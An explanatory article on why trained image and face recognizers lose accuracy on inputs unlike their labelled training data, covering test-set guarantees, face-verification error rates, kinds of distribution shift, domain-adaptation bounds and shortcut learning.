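# Why learned recognizers fail on unfamiliar inputs, and the case for training without labelled sets

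## How a recognizer learns from labelled examples

In machine learning, a recognizer is a trained model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to a category or an identity. A phone uses one to unlock for its owner's face, and so does a program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. Most recognizers learn from a labelled set, a fixed collection of examples that each come with the answer the model should give. They can be very accurate on inputs like those examples but unreliable on others. Some researchers therefore want to give up fixed labelled sets and train in other ways, for instance by letting a program play against itself or practise in a simulator.

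### From pixels to probabilities

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a face recognizer of the same name, built at Facebook, that takes colour images 152 pixels wide and 152 high. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so each image is a list of 69,312 numbers.

A neural network classifier is a function that turns such a list into one score for each of a fixed set of categories. Each of its layers computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, usually replaces negative results with zero, and passes the outcome to the next layer. The weights are also called parameters, and DeepFace has more than 120 million of them. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

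The scores that come out at the end can be any numbers at all. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities. If $o_k$ is the score for category $k$, the probability of that category is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(o_k)}{\sum_h \exp(o_h)}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the categories. Suppose a network knows only cats, dogs and horses, and gives a photograph the scores 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The probabilities always add up to 100% across the categories the network knows, so a photograph of a teapot would also come out as some mixture of cat, dog and horse. The formula has no place for "none of these".

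### Training as minimising an average

Training needs a measure of how wrong each answer is, called the loss. DeepFace and most other classifiers use $-\log p_k$, where $k$ is the correct category, so the loss is largest when the network is confident in a wrong answer. If the photograph above shows a cat, the loss is 0.41. If it shows a horse, to which the network gave 9%, the loss is 2.41.

Averaging the loss over the whole labelled set gives the empirical risk. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a textbook for courses at the University of Copenhagen, writes it as

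$$\hat{L}(h,S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(X_i),Y_i\big)$$

Here $S$ is the labelled set, $n$ the number of examples in it, $X_i$ an input, $Y_i$ its label, $h$ the recognizer and $\ell$ the loss. Empirical risk minimisation means looking for parameters that make this average small. For a large network, the training program repeatedly takes a batch of examples, works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss on that batch, and moves every parameter slightly that way. Taigman and colleagues used batches of 128 faces and went through their data about 15 times, which took three days.

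What a developer really wants to be small is a different quantity, the expected loss on new inputs, or simply the risk:

$$L(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\big]$$

The risk is the expected loss over the true distribution of inputs and labels, which nobody has access to. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that computing the risk of a medical predictor, for example, would require having seen all possible patients. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), developers instead minimise the average loss over the available examples, in the hope that this approximately minimises the risk.

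### What a test score guarantees

A low loss on the training examples does not by itself show that a recognizer will work on new inputs. Seldin illustrates this with a rule that stores the whole labelled set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example. The rule makes no errors on its training data, since the closest example to any stored input is that input itself, but it usually makes errors on new data. Developers therefore keep part of the labelled data out of training and report the error on this test set.

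That figure deserves trust under one central assumption: training examples, test examples and future inputs all come independently from the same fixed probability distribution, the training distribution. Statisticians abbreviate this to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. If it holds, and if the test set played no part in choosing the recognizer, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the true error. A result known as Hoeffding's inequality also limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

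$$L(h) \le \hat{L}(h,S) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $S$ is now the test set, $n$ its size, and the loss counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Take 10,000 test images and a confidence of 95%, so that $\delta$ is 0.05. The square root comes to about 0.012. A recognizer that errs on 5% of those images then has a true error rate of at most 6.2%, at that level of confidence. This is a strong guarantee for how little it asks. It holds for a network of any size, and it requires no understanding of how the network reaches its answers.

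A developer can easily break the condition about choosing by trying many recognizers on the same test set and keeping the best one, which partly selects for luck. For a choice among $M$ candidates, $\ln(M/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the formula, and with a thousand candidates the margin in the example grows from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. Seldin adds that the same thing happens across a field when many research groups compete on one public dataset and publish their best results, and he considers many popular datasets "heavily overfitted" for this reason.

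Even with a fresh test set, the guarantee covers only the average error. If one photograph in a hundred shows a face in deep shadow, and the recognizer gets half of those wrong, those errors add only half a percentage point to the total. But a person who always stands in deep shadow can expect the recognizer to be wrong about half the time.

The larger problem is the assumption that new data come from the same distribution as the test data. When they don't, Seldin writes, the test figures "clearly do not represent the quantity we are interested in". Testing on more images from the same distribution does not solve this. A million test images would shrink the margin of error in the example to about 0.1 points, but the result would still describe only that distribution. A developer cannot always keep the distribution fixed, because using a model may change it. Seldin describes a program that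 predicts congestion on a network link, whose predictions are no longer accurate once operators use them to reroute traffic.

The mathematics guarantees neither success nor failure on a different distribution, and *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that in some cases developers "get lucky" and the model works anyway. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) divides the assumption into two parts, one about the distribution of the inputs and the other about the relation between inputs and labels. Either the distribution or the relation can change without the other.

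### The steps of a face recognizer

A classifier has a fixed list of categories, but a face recognizer at a border gate has to handle travellers who were not in any training data. Retraining a network for each of them would be impractical. DeepFace shows the usual solution, which is to train a network to name a few thousand people and then keep only the part that describes faces.

The first step is detection, which finds the face in the photograph and cuts it out. Alignment then brings every face into a standard position. DeepFace first locates six points (the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose, the mouth) and scales, rotates and shifts the image to move those points to fixed places. This cannot correct for a head turned sideways, so the program next finds 67 further points, fits them to a generic three-dimensional model of a head, and warps the image until the face looks straight ahead.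 Accuracy on a standard test was 87.9% with no alignment, 94.3% with only the six-point correction, and at least 95.9% for one network with the full procedure.

The network takes the aligned image and outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. Taigman and colleagues trained the network as an ordinary classifier on 4.4 million Facebook photographs of 4,030 people, with 800 to 1,200 photographs of each. People had supplied the labels, and about 3% of such labels are wrong. The final layer produced one score per person, and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities. After training, the team removed that layer and used the output of the layer before it as the embedding. To tell thousands of people apart, the network had to produce numbers that stay similar across photographs of one person and differ between people, and such numbers can also describe people it was not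 trained on.

To compare two photographs, DeepFace scales their embeddings to length one and takes the inner product, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Because none of the numbers is negative, this similarity score lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score means more similar faces. If the score is at or above a threshold, the system classifies the photographs as showing the same person.

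In the first of two tests, DeepFace had to name people who appeared in its training photographs. The team tested it on the newest 5% of each person's photographs, which they had held back to imitate aging between pictures, and it misnamed 8.7% of them. When the team cut the training data to a tenth but kept the same people, the error rose to 20.7%.

The second test used people who were not in the training data. Labeled Faces in the Wild, then the standard benchmark, contains 6,000 pairs of celebrity photographs, and the task is to decide whether both photographs in a pair show the same person. A single DeepFace network, with no training on the benchmark, was correct on 95.9% of pairs. A combination of several networks, with some training on the benchmark's own pairs, reached 97.35%. Humans who saw the same faces cropped scored 97.53%.

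The team had checked by name that none of the celebrities was in the training data, so the embedding did work on new people and on photographs from a new source. The new photographs were probably easier than the training ones, though. Taigman and colleagues remark that social-media snapshots vary more in quality, lighting and expression than the benchmark's pictures, which were mostly taken by professional photographers. On pairs of YouTube videos, whose frames are blurrier, accuracy was 91.4%, even after the team had tuned the comparison on other pairs from the same collection. They also warned, citing earlier work, that training on one distribution of faces and testing on another hurts performance considerably.

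Individual steps have improved a great deal since then, but the sequence has remained. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) describes current systems as a sequence of detection and alignment, embedding, comparison and threshold.

### Two kinds of error, and where to put the threshold

Unlocking a phone or passing a passport gate involves one-to-one verification, in which the system compares a new photograph with the stored photograph of the person the user claims to be. Its false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons it wrongly accepts, and its false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons it wrongly rejects. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* explains that testers measure these rates by running a very large number of comparisons, sorting the scores into same-person and different-person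 sets, and counting how many in each set fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

An invented example with ten comparisons of each kind shows the trade-off. The same-person scores are 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.69, 0.62 and 0.48, and the different-person scores are 0.66, 0.57, 0.52, 0.44, 0.39, 0.35, 0.30, 0.26, 0.21 and 0.15.

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
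|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30% (0.66, 0.57 and 0.52 pass) | 10% (0.48 fails) |
| 0.60 | 10% (0.66 passes) | 10% (0.48 fails) |
| 0.70 | 0% | 30% (0.69, 0.62 and 0.48 fail) |

No threshold removes both errors, because one pair of strangers scored higher than two genuine pairs. Only a better embedding could separate them. Where to set the threshold is a policy decision for the system's owner and depends on which error does more harm. NIST suggests that one false match in 10,000 comparisons might be reasonable for a phone.

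A raw score can't be interpreted without these rates. Grother ran several algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm returned a score of 6803.72 and a 2025 algorithm returned 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because with either algorithm fewer than one in two million comparisons of different people would score as high. A 2014 algorithm returned 2521, but 48% of its comparisons of different people would score as high, so the match failed.

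One-to-many search is the harder task of determining who, if anyone, in a database is the person in a photograph. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) says that if the person is in the database, a good system should include their picture among the candidates it returns, preferably first. If the person is not in the database, no candidate should score above the threshold. Police investigators often work without a threshold and have the system return a fixed number of candidates, say eight, for a human to review, so it returns eight even when the right person is not in the database.

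With a threshold, the size of the database becomes a problem in its own right. Many systems carry out a search as $N$ separate comparisons, one for each person enrolled. In that case, according to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, the chance that a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a match is

$$\text{FPIR} = 1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N$$

FMR is the false match rate, and FPIR is the false positive identification rate. When FMR is much smaller than $1/N$, FPIR is close to $N$ times FMR. The phone's rate of one in 10,000, applied to a database of 10,000 people, would give a false positive in 63% of such searches. Bringing that down to 1% would require raising the threshold until the false match rate was about one in a million, which would also cause more missed matches. The formula does not fit every product, because a significant minority of search algorithms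 work differently, and some keep the false positive rate steady as the database grows.

Both error rates, like the test error of any classifier, are averages over the comparisons used to measure them. An owner who picks a threshold using sharp, front-facing portraits knows the false match rate only for such portraits. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of pose, lighting, expression, resolution and blur within which face recognition should work. One strict version allows the head to turn or nod by no more than five degrees. The system still computes a score for a photograph outside the envelope and compares it with the same threshold, but the error rates measured inside the envelope may no longer apply.

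## What counts as an input outside the training distribution

A test score is valid only for new data from the same distribution as the test data. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) uses a strict definition, under which a problem is in-distribution only if the processes that generate the training and test examples are indistinguishable. By that standard, almost every product operates out of distribution, including any classifier trained on pictures from the web and used to sort one user's photographs. The definition doesn't separate harmless differences from damaging ones, so researchers usually begin by asking what has changed.

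### Four kinds of shift

Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for the correct answer. Their joint distribution splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

We can write the joint distribution of images $x$ and correct answers $y$ as $P(x)P(y\mid x)$ or as $P(y)P(x\mid y)$. In the first form, $P(x)$ is how often each image occurs, and $P(y\mid x)$ is how likely each answer is to be right for a given image. In the second, $P(y)$ is how often each answer is right, and $P(x\mid y)$ describes what the images with that answer look like. A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use.

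In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ does not. A face recognizer trained on daylight photographs and used at night receives different images, but the correct label for any given image stays the same.

*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) defines label shift as a change in $P(y)$ while $P(x\mid y)$ stays fixed. Suppose an office door camera is trained on photographs of identical twins, with nine of Anna for every one of Beth. At that ratio, a new picture of one of the twins has a 90% chance of showing Anna. If Beth starts coming in as often as Anna, the chance drops to 50%, though neither twin looks any different. A recognizer that has learned the old proportions will name Anna too often.

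Concept shift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$. If the door system sorts faces into "admit" and "refuse" and an employee resigns, the correct label for the same face in the same light changes from "admit" to "refuse", and this change can't be detected from the images.

The remaining kind is an input from a class that the recognizer never trained on. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, calls this semantic shift and defines it as training and test data having no labels in common. A stranger's photograph is such an input for the classifier that supplied DeepFace's embedding. A stranger is routine for the finished system, which compares photographs, because any pair shows either the same person or different people.

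The term "out-of-distribution" covers different kinds of shift. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) warn that people may think they have made progress on out-of-distribution data when they have done so only in limited cases, and they ask researchers to state which shifts they have considered.

### One recognizer, several accuracy figures

Imagine a recognizer that decides whether two photographs show the same person, and that is right 99% of the time by day and 80% of the time by night. On a test set with 5% night images its accuracy is

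$$0.95 \times 99\% + 0.05 \times 80\% = 98.05\%$$

The owner then installs the model at a site where 60% of the images are taken at night. The same calculation with the new shares gives an accuracy of 87.6%. The error rate rises more than sixfold, from 1.95% to 12.4%, though the model has not changed and is no worse on any particular photograph.

The owner could not have predicted this from the test score alone. A recognizer that is 98.05% accurate at all hours would get the same test score and be just as accurate at the new site. One that is 100% accurate by day and 61% accurate by night would also score 98.05% on the test, but its accuracy would fall to 76.6% at the new site. To forecast the drop, the owner needs the recognizer's accuracy by day and by night, and the share of day and night inputs at the new site.

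A new site may produce the same two kinds of image that occurred in training, but in different proportions. Researchers also call this kind of covariate shift a subpopulation shift. A distribution can therefore shift without producing any out-of-distribution inputs, if that term means inputs that the training distribution would rarely or never produce.

### Failures with other causes

A network can overfit even when new inputs come from the training distribution. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) describes an extreme case from an earlier experiment, in which a standard network learned all of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, after researchers had randomly shuffled the labels. Such a network has memorised its examples and can only guess on new images from the same source. A held-out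 test set reveals this problem, but it can't reveal a failure on a distribution if it contains no images from that distribution.

Errors on rare inputs are harder to separate from errors on unfamiliar ones. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a training set can have "holes", such as breeds missing from a collection of cats and dogs. A breed with no pictures differs only in degree from a breed with three. In practice, what matters is whether each kind of input is as common in use as it was in testing. If faces in deep shadow are no more common in use, the test score already includes the errors on them, but if they become more common, the same weakness lowers accuracy below that score.

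An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately sought out or altered to make a model fail. According to *p-DkNN* (2022), it can differ so little from a genuine photograph that a human still sees the right answer. Random sampling would practically never produce it, so it counts as out-of-distribution even if the camera, the light and the people are all familiar. Average error rates are of little use here because the attacker does not draw inputs at random.

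### A bound on the damage

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much error a shift can cause in a task with two possible answers. They call the training distribution the source, $S$, and the distribution in use the target, $T$. For a recognizer $h$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

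The left side is the error on the target, and the first term on the right is the error on the source. The second term measures how far apart the two distributions are, relative to the set $\mathcal{H}$ of recognizers that training can choose from, such as all possible parameter settings of one network. Any two recognizers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images. The largest difference between these two fractions, over all pairs, is half the divergence. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single recognizer in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves.

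Let $h^*$ be that best joint recognizer. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding the target error of $h^*$, the source errors of both recognizers, and half the divergence gives the bound.

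Without $\lambda$ the bound would miss concept shift. If the office swapped "admit" and "refuse" for everybody, the images would stay the same and the divergence would be zero. But every answer a recognizer got right under the old rule would be wrong under the new one, and vice versa, so its two errors would always add up to 1. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise notes that reducing the divergence to zero may not be enough.

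The day-and-night recognizer shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains two recognizers that agree on every day image and disagree on every night image. They disagree on 5% of the source and 60% of the target, so the second term is 0.55. Adding the source error of 0.0195 gives a bound of about 0.57, even with $\lambda$ at zero. The true target error is 0.124, and flipping a coin would give 0.5. The bound is this loose because the divergence is set by the pair of recognizers in $\mathcal{H}$ whose disagreement changes most between source and target, regardless of which recognizer is being evaluated.

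Using the bound on a real network brings further trouble. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence from unlabelled images, by training a classifier to tell source from target: the better it does, the further apart they are. For this they add a margin of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

where $m'$ is the number of unlabelled images from each distribution, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level, and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that recognizers in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. With a million images from each side and a VC dimension of 120 million, one for each of DeepFace's parameters, the margin is about 236. An error rate cannot exceed 1. Nor can anyone measure $\lambda$ without labels from the target, and with enough of those a developer could measure the target error directly.

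Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed about two dozen bounds of this family and noted that very few papers had computed the value of their bounds. They adapted four for neural networks and tested them on images of digits and X-rays, under favourable assumptions. All four were above 1, and therefore uninformative. Some became informative when the method could use part of the training data to choose a starting point, and the tightest bound they could compute relied on importance weighting.

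Importance weighting multiplies each source example by its kind's frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. In the example, each night image would count 12 times (60% divided by 5%) and each day image 0.42 times, and the reweighted test error would be exactly 12.4%. The method requires every kind of example in the target to occur in the source as well. If the test set had contained no night images, no weighting could have made up for their absence.

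### When a single photograph is outside

So far we have compared whole distributions. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes deciding whether a single photograph is out-of-distribution as a hypothesis test on a sample of one. Someone has to choose what quantity to compute from the photograph, and the threshold for rejecting the hypothesis that it came from the training distribution.

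*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that probability density alone cannot determine whether an input is outside the training distribution, because the density of continuous data depends on how the data are represented. Suppose images have a brightness $b$ between 0 and 1 with density $2b$, so that darker images have lower density. Recording $b^2$ instead loses no information, but the density becomes 1 everywhere, and the same dark images now have the same density as all the others.

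Accuracy can fall gradually as inputs change, so it doesn't give a sharp border between inputs inside and outside the training distribution. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) took a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories and raised the brightness step by step. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%. They ask whether the pictures at the second level should count as outside, since the network still gets most of them right. They also cite a geometric result that new images are almost never weighted averages of the training images, so even ordinary test images require some extrapolation.

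Four cases from face recognition show how much depends on choices of this sort.

A masked face seems to be a case of covariate shift, since the mask changes the image but not who the person is. How unfamiliar it is depends on how many masked faces the training set contained. The mask also hides evidence, so if two people look alike around the eyes, no recognizer could reliably tell them apart in masked photographs. Training on more masked faces would fix only the errors that come from unfamiliarity.

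**The same person 30 years older.** A photograph of a 60-year-old is ordinary if the training set contains many people of that age. But for a system that compares photographs, a picture at 30 paired with a picture at 60 and the answer "same person" may still be unfamiliar. In a classifier with fixed names, the case can also become a concept shift, because a face that was correctly labelled as the mother in old family photographs may now belong to the daughter.

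A drawing of a face is clearly outside the training distribution of a recognizer trained only on photographs, but it may not be for a model trained on the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) divides part of LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million captioned images, into 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions such as drawings. CLIP, a model that learns by matching images to captions, did much worse on renditions when trained only on natural images, so its success with drawings came largely from having seen them in training. The right response to a drawing also depends on the recognizer's use, since a photo archive may want a drawing of Anna filed under Anna, while a passport gate should refuse it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) allows for this with an alternative definition, under which the inputs to detect are those to which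 a model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

A face recognizer may be given a familiar face photographed with a new camera. Le Lan and Dinh describe an image as the product of an object, the lighting, and the camera's position, lens and sensor. Here only the lens and sensor differ. If the new sensor leaves a faint noise pattern that the old one never produced, a program could always tell the two cameras' images apart, and the two distributions would have no image in common. The recognizer might ignore the pattern and be just as accurate as before, so two distributions can be completely separate without any loss of accuracy.

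### Whether a web-scale dataset has a distribution

A researcher can look through the training images in a small labelled set. For models trained on the web, Lin and colleagues call the boundary between inside and outside "ill-defined", because the categories are open-ended and most leading developers do not release their training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) add in *LAION-C* that the older tests are no longer meaningful. ImageNet-C, long the standard test, adds noise, blur and similar damage to photographs, but LAION-400M already contains many noisy and blurred pictures, so a high score may show only that the model was trained on similar damage.

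*LAION-C* constructs images that even the web is unlikely to contain, such as photographs rebuilt as mosaics of other pictures or cut into bent vertical lines. To check that these images are further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, Li and colleagues computed a standard distance between sets of image embeddings. It was about 70 between LAION and their own images and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This supports ranking the two datasets by distance from LAION, but it doesn't establish how far an image must be to count as outside the training distribution. They also cite the greater difficulty of their images as evidence, which is weaker because an image can be hard to recognize without being unfamiliar.

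*Contextures* (2025) instead treats the training sets of such models as so large that test samples are very unlikely to be missing from them. On that view, only changes in proportion are left to study, as in the day-and-night example. The bent lines of *LAION-C* are a counterexample, though an artificial one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises a more practical difficulty, which is that the task rule can change even when the inputs are familiar.

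Other replies change the definition. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, note that large models train in several stages on different data, and they call an input out-of-distribution only with respect to a named stage. A request for code in an odd format may be familiar from the first stage, which uses general text, but unfamiliar from the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions. This definition is more precise, but applying it still requires a threshold and some knowledge of data that are often secret. Guérin and colleagues would drop the distribution and ask only whether the model's answer is correct, which is unambiguous wherever labels exist. Under that definition, though, saying that a model failed because the input was outside its scope explains nothing, because "outside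 its scope" only means that the model failed.

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, go further and deny that any dataset, however large, has a true data-generating distribution. They imagine a bank with millions of records in which only three people share a very favourable profile, and two of them defaulted. Nobody would say that the true probability of default for that profile is two thirds. Counting over 20 years instead of 10 could change the figure completely, so the "distribution" depends on which population one chooses to count. They accept the idea as a useful idealisation for stable settings such as gambling devices. In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2026), they direct the argument at the social world in particular.

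They propose to name a finite population, such as all the comparisons a border gate will make next year, and to ask how the available sample differs from it. Classical learning theory survives this almost unchanged. Borrowing from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, they express the gap between the average error in the population and in the sample through three quantities. In absolute size it is

$$|\rho|\,\sqrt{\frac{N-l}{l}}\;\sigma_E$$

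where $N$ is the size of the population, $l$ the size of the sample, $\sigma_E$ the spread of the errors, and $\rho$ the correlation between being in the sample and being an error. Suppose the new site of the day-and-night recognizer makes 10,000 comparisons, 60% of them at night, and the owner tests on 1,000 of these, only 5% of them from the night. The gap of 10.45 percentage points then corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.11 in size. The owner could not detect it by studying the sample, which contains no record of the comparisons left out.

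## Why accuracy on familiar inputs does not carry over

A test score covers only data from the same distribution as the training set, which does not explain why recognizers do so much worse on other data. The usual explanation is that many different rules fit the labelled set equally well, and the one the network learns may depend on features that go with the right answer only in that set. Biases built into the network and the training method determine which rule it learns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "shortcut" for rules that do well on standard tests but fail under other conditions. Researchers also use it for the features behind such rules.

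How often training ends in a shortcut depends on what it prefers, which is the hardest of the three premises to pin down.

### Many rules fit the same examples

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to go by position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the team moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing. A held-out test with the original arrangement could not have revealed which rule the network had learned, because all three rules pass it.

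D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many recognizers with about the same held-out score. Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard model, an infected person passes the disease to $\beta$ others per day and stays infectious for $D$ days. While almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts reveal only that difference. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ the rate is 0.2, and with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ it is also 0.2. But the share of the population infected at the peak is

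$$1 - \frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

which is 30% in the first case and 4.5% in the second. More data from the early weeks would not help to choose between them.

To look for the same problem in image recognition, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. In a second experiment, ten copies of a model for diagnosing eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

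However, pixelation lowered the networks' average accuracy by about 56 points, while the copies differed from one another by only a few. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative, because changing the seed produces only some of the possible rules. Still, a failure that 50 copies share must come mostly from the data, architecture and training method they have in common.

### What training prefers

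Inductive bias is a training procedure's tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others. It depends on the architecture, the training data, the loss and the method of adjusting the weights, according to Geirhos and colleagues. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, would not have learned the position rule for stars and moons. Geirhos and colleagues also cite evidence that the usual training method, gradient descent, steers networks towards simple functions, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

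They conclude that networks "always learn the easiest possible solution". That claim could be circular, since "easiest" may just mean whatever the network learned. Making predictions from it requires identifying the easiest rule beforehand, and they concede that firm statements are possible only for simple cases.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works through one such case. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let each image consist of two numbers: $ay$ for the animal's shape and $by$ for a shortcut such as the background. In training, both always agree with the label, so either is sufficient. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and answers with the sign of the total. Gradient descent on the usual loss moves towards the weights that, for a given overall size, push the training examples' scores furthest from zero. Those weights are in the ratio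 $a:b$. If the background now reverses, the score of an image labelled $+1$ is proportional to

$$a^2 - b^2$$

With $a=1$ and $b=2$ this is $-3$, so the answer is wrong. The shape always matched the correct label in training, but the background determines the answer here because its signal is larger. "Simplicity" is a slightly misleading word here, since a rule based on shape alone would be exactly as simple as one based on background alone.

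### A background that is right 95% of the time

Most real shortcuts also fail on some training examples. Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In 950 of them the background matches the animal, with cows on grass and camels on sand, and in the other 50 the backgrounds are swapped. Where the recognizer will be used, the background matches only half the time. Three possible recognizers would perform as follows.

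| Recognizer | Familiar images (95% match) | In use (50% match) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background | 95% | 50% |
| Uses only the shape, and is right 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |
| Uses both: 99% right if they match, 40% if they conflict | 96% | 69.5% |

The recognizer that ignores the background has the lowest test score but the highest accuracy in use. A developer who chooses by test score will pick the third recognizer and lose more than 26 points of accuracy. A large network may reach 100% on its training photographs by relying on the background and memorising the 50 exceptions.

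Better training might not help. If the two clues err independently, the best way to combine them is to add their log-odds. A clue that is right with probability $p$ has a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.20 for the shape and 2.94 for the background. When they disagree, the best rule for the familiar distribution follows the background, so it is right 95% of the time there and 50% of the time in use. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this failure from underspecification, because here the shortcut contains information that the intended feature lacks. They mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they found suspicious, perhaps for reasons not visible in the photograph, so a recognizer would have to use the ink to get the best possible test score.

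Alavi produced an extreme version with a real network and pictures of cats and dogs. Each picture had four artificial markers (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating), and each marker agreed with the label 95% of the time. The network was right on 99.2% of familiar pictures but got none right on the worst combination of reversed markers. Using the animals alone gave only about 73% accuracy, so a network that ignored the markers would have scored much lower on the ordinary test.

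### Texture and shape

The best-known evidence about what image networks use comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The team used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images in which the shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. Four convolutional networks (CNNs) classified the same images.

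Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. The team then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time. It also coped better with every kind of image distortion the team tried except blur. Since the architecture was the same, the preference for texture had come largely from the data.

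Small patches contain enough information to classify many ImageNet photographs, but an ordinary network might still use other information. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images. A network of the same design, trained and tested on the repainted images, reached 10%.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the design of the earlier repainting test affected its result. They point out that the repainting spread texture over the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. Their own test removes one kind of information at a time. With texture smoothed away, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy, and people kept 98%. When they cut the images into a grid of 36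 pieces and shuffled them, which destroys the shape of parts but leaves texture intact, the network kept only 28% and people kept 76%. They conclude that the network relied mainly on local shape. But shuffling also creates artificial edges, as they acknowledge, and these may have caused some of the drop.

Other researchers have found faults in the original score. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), hiding the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks by as much as training on repainted images had. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that the score is a ratio, so a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same result as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. They built a new test from separate shape and texture images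 that people could easily identify. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old images but 0.49, almost exactly balanced, on the new test.

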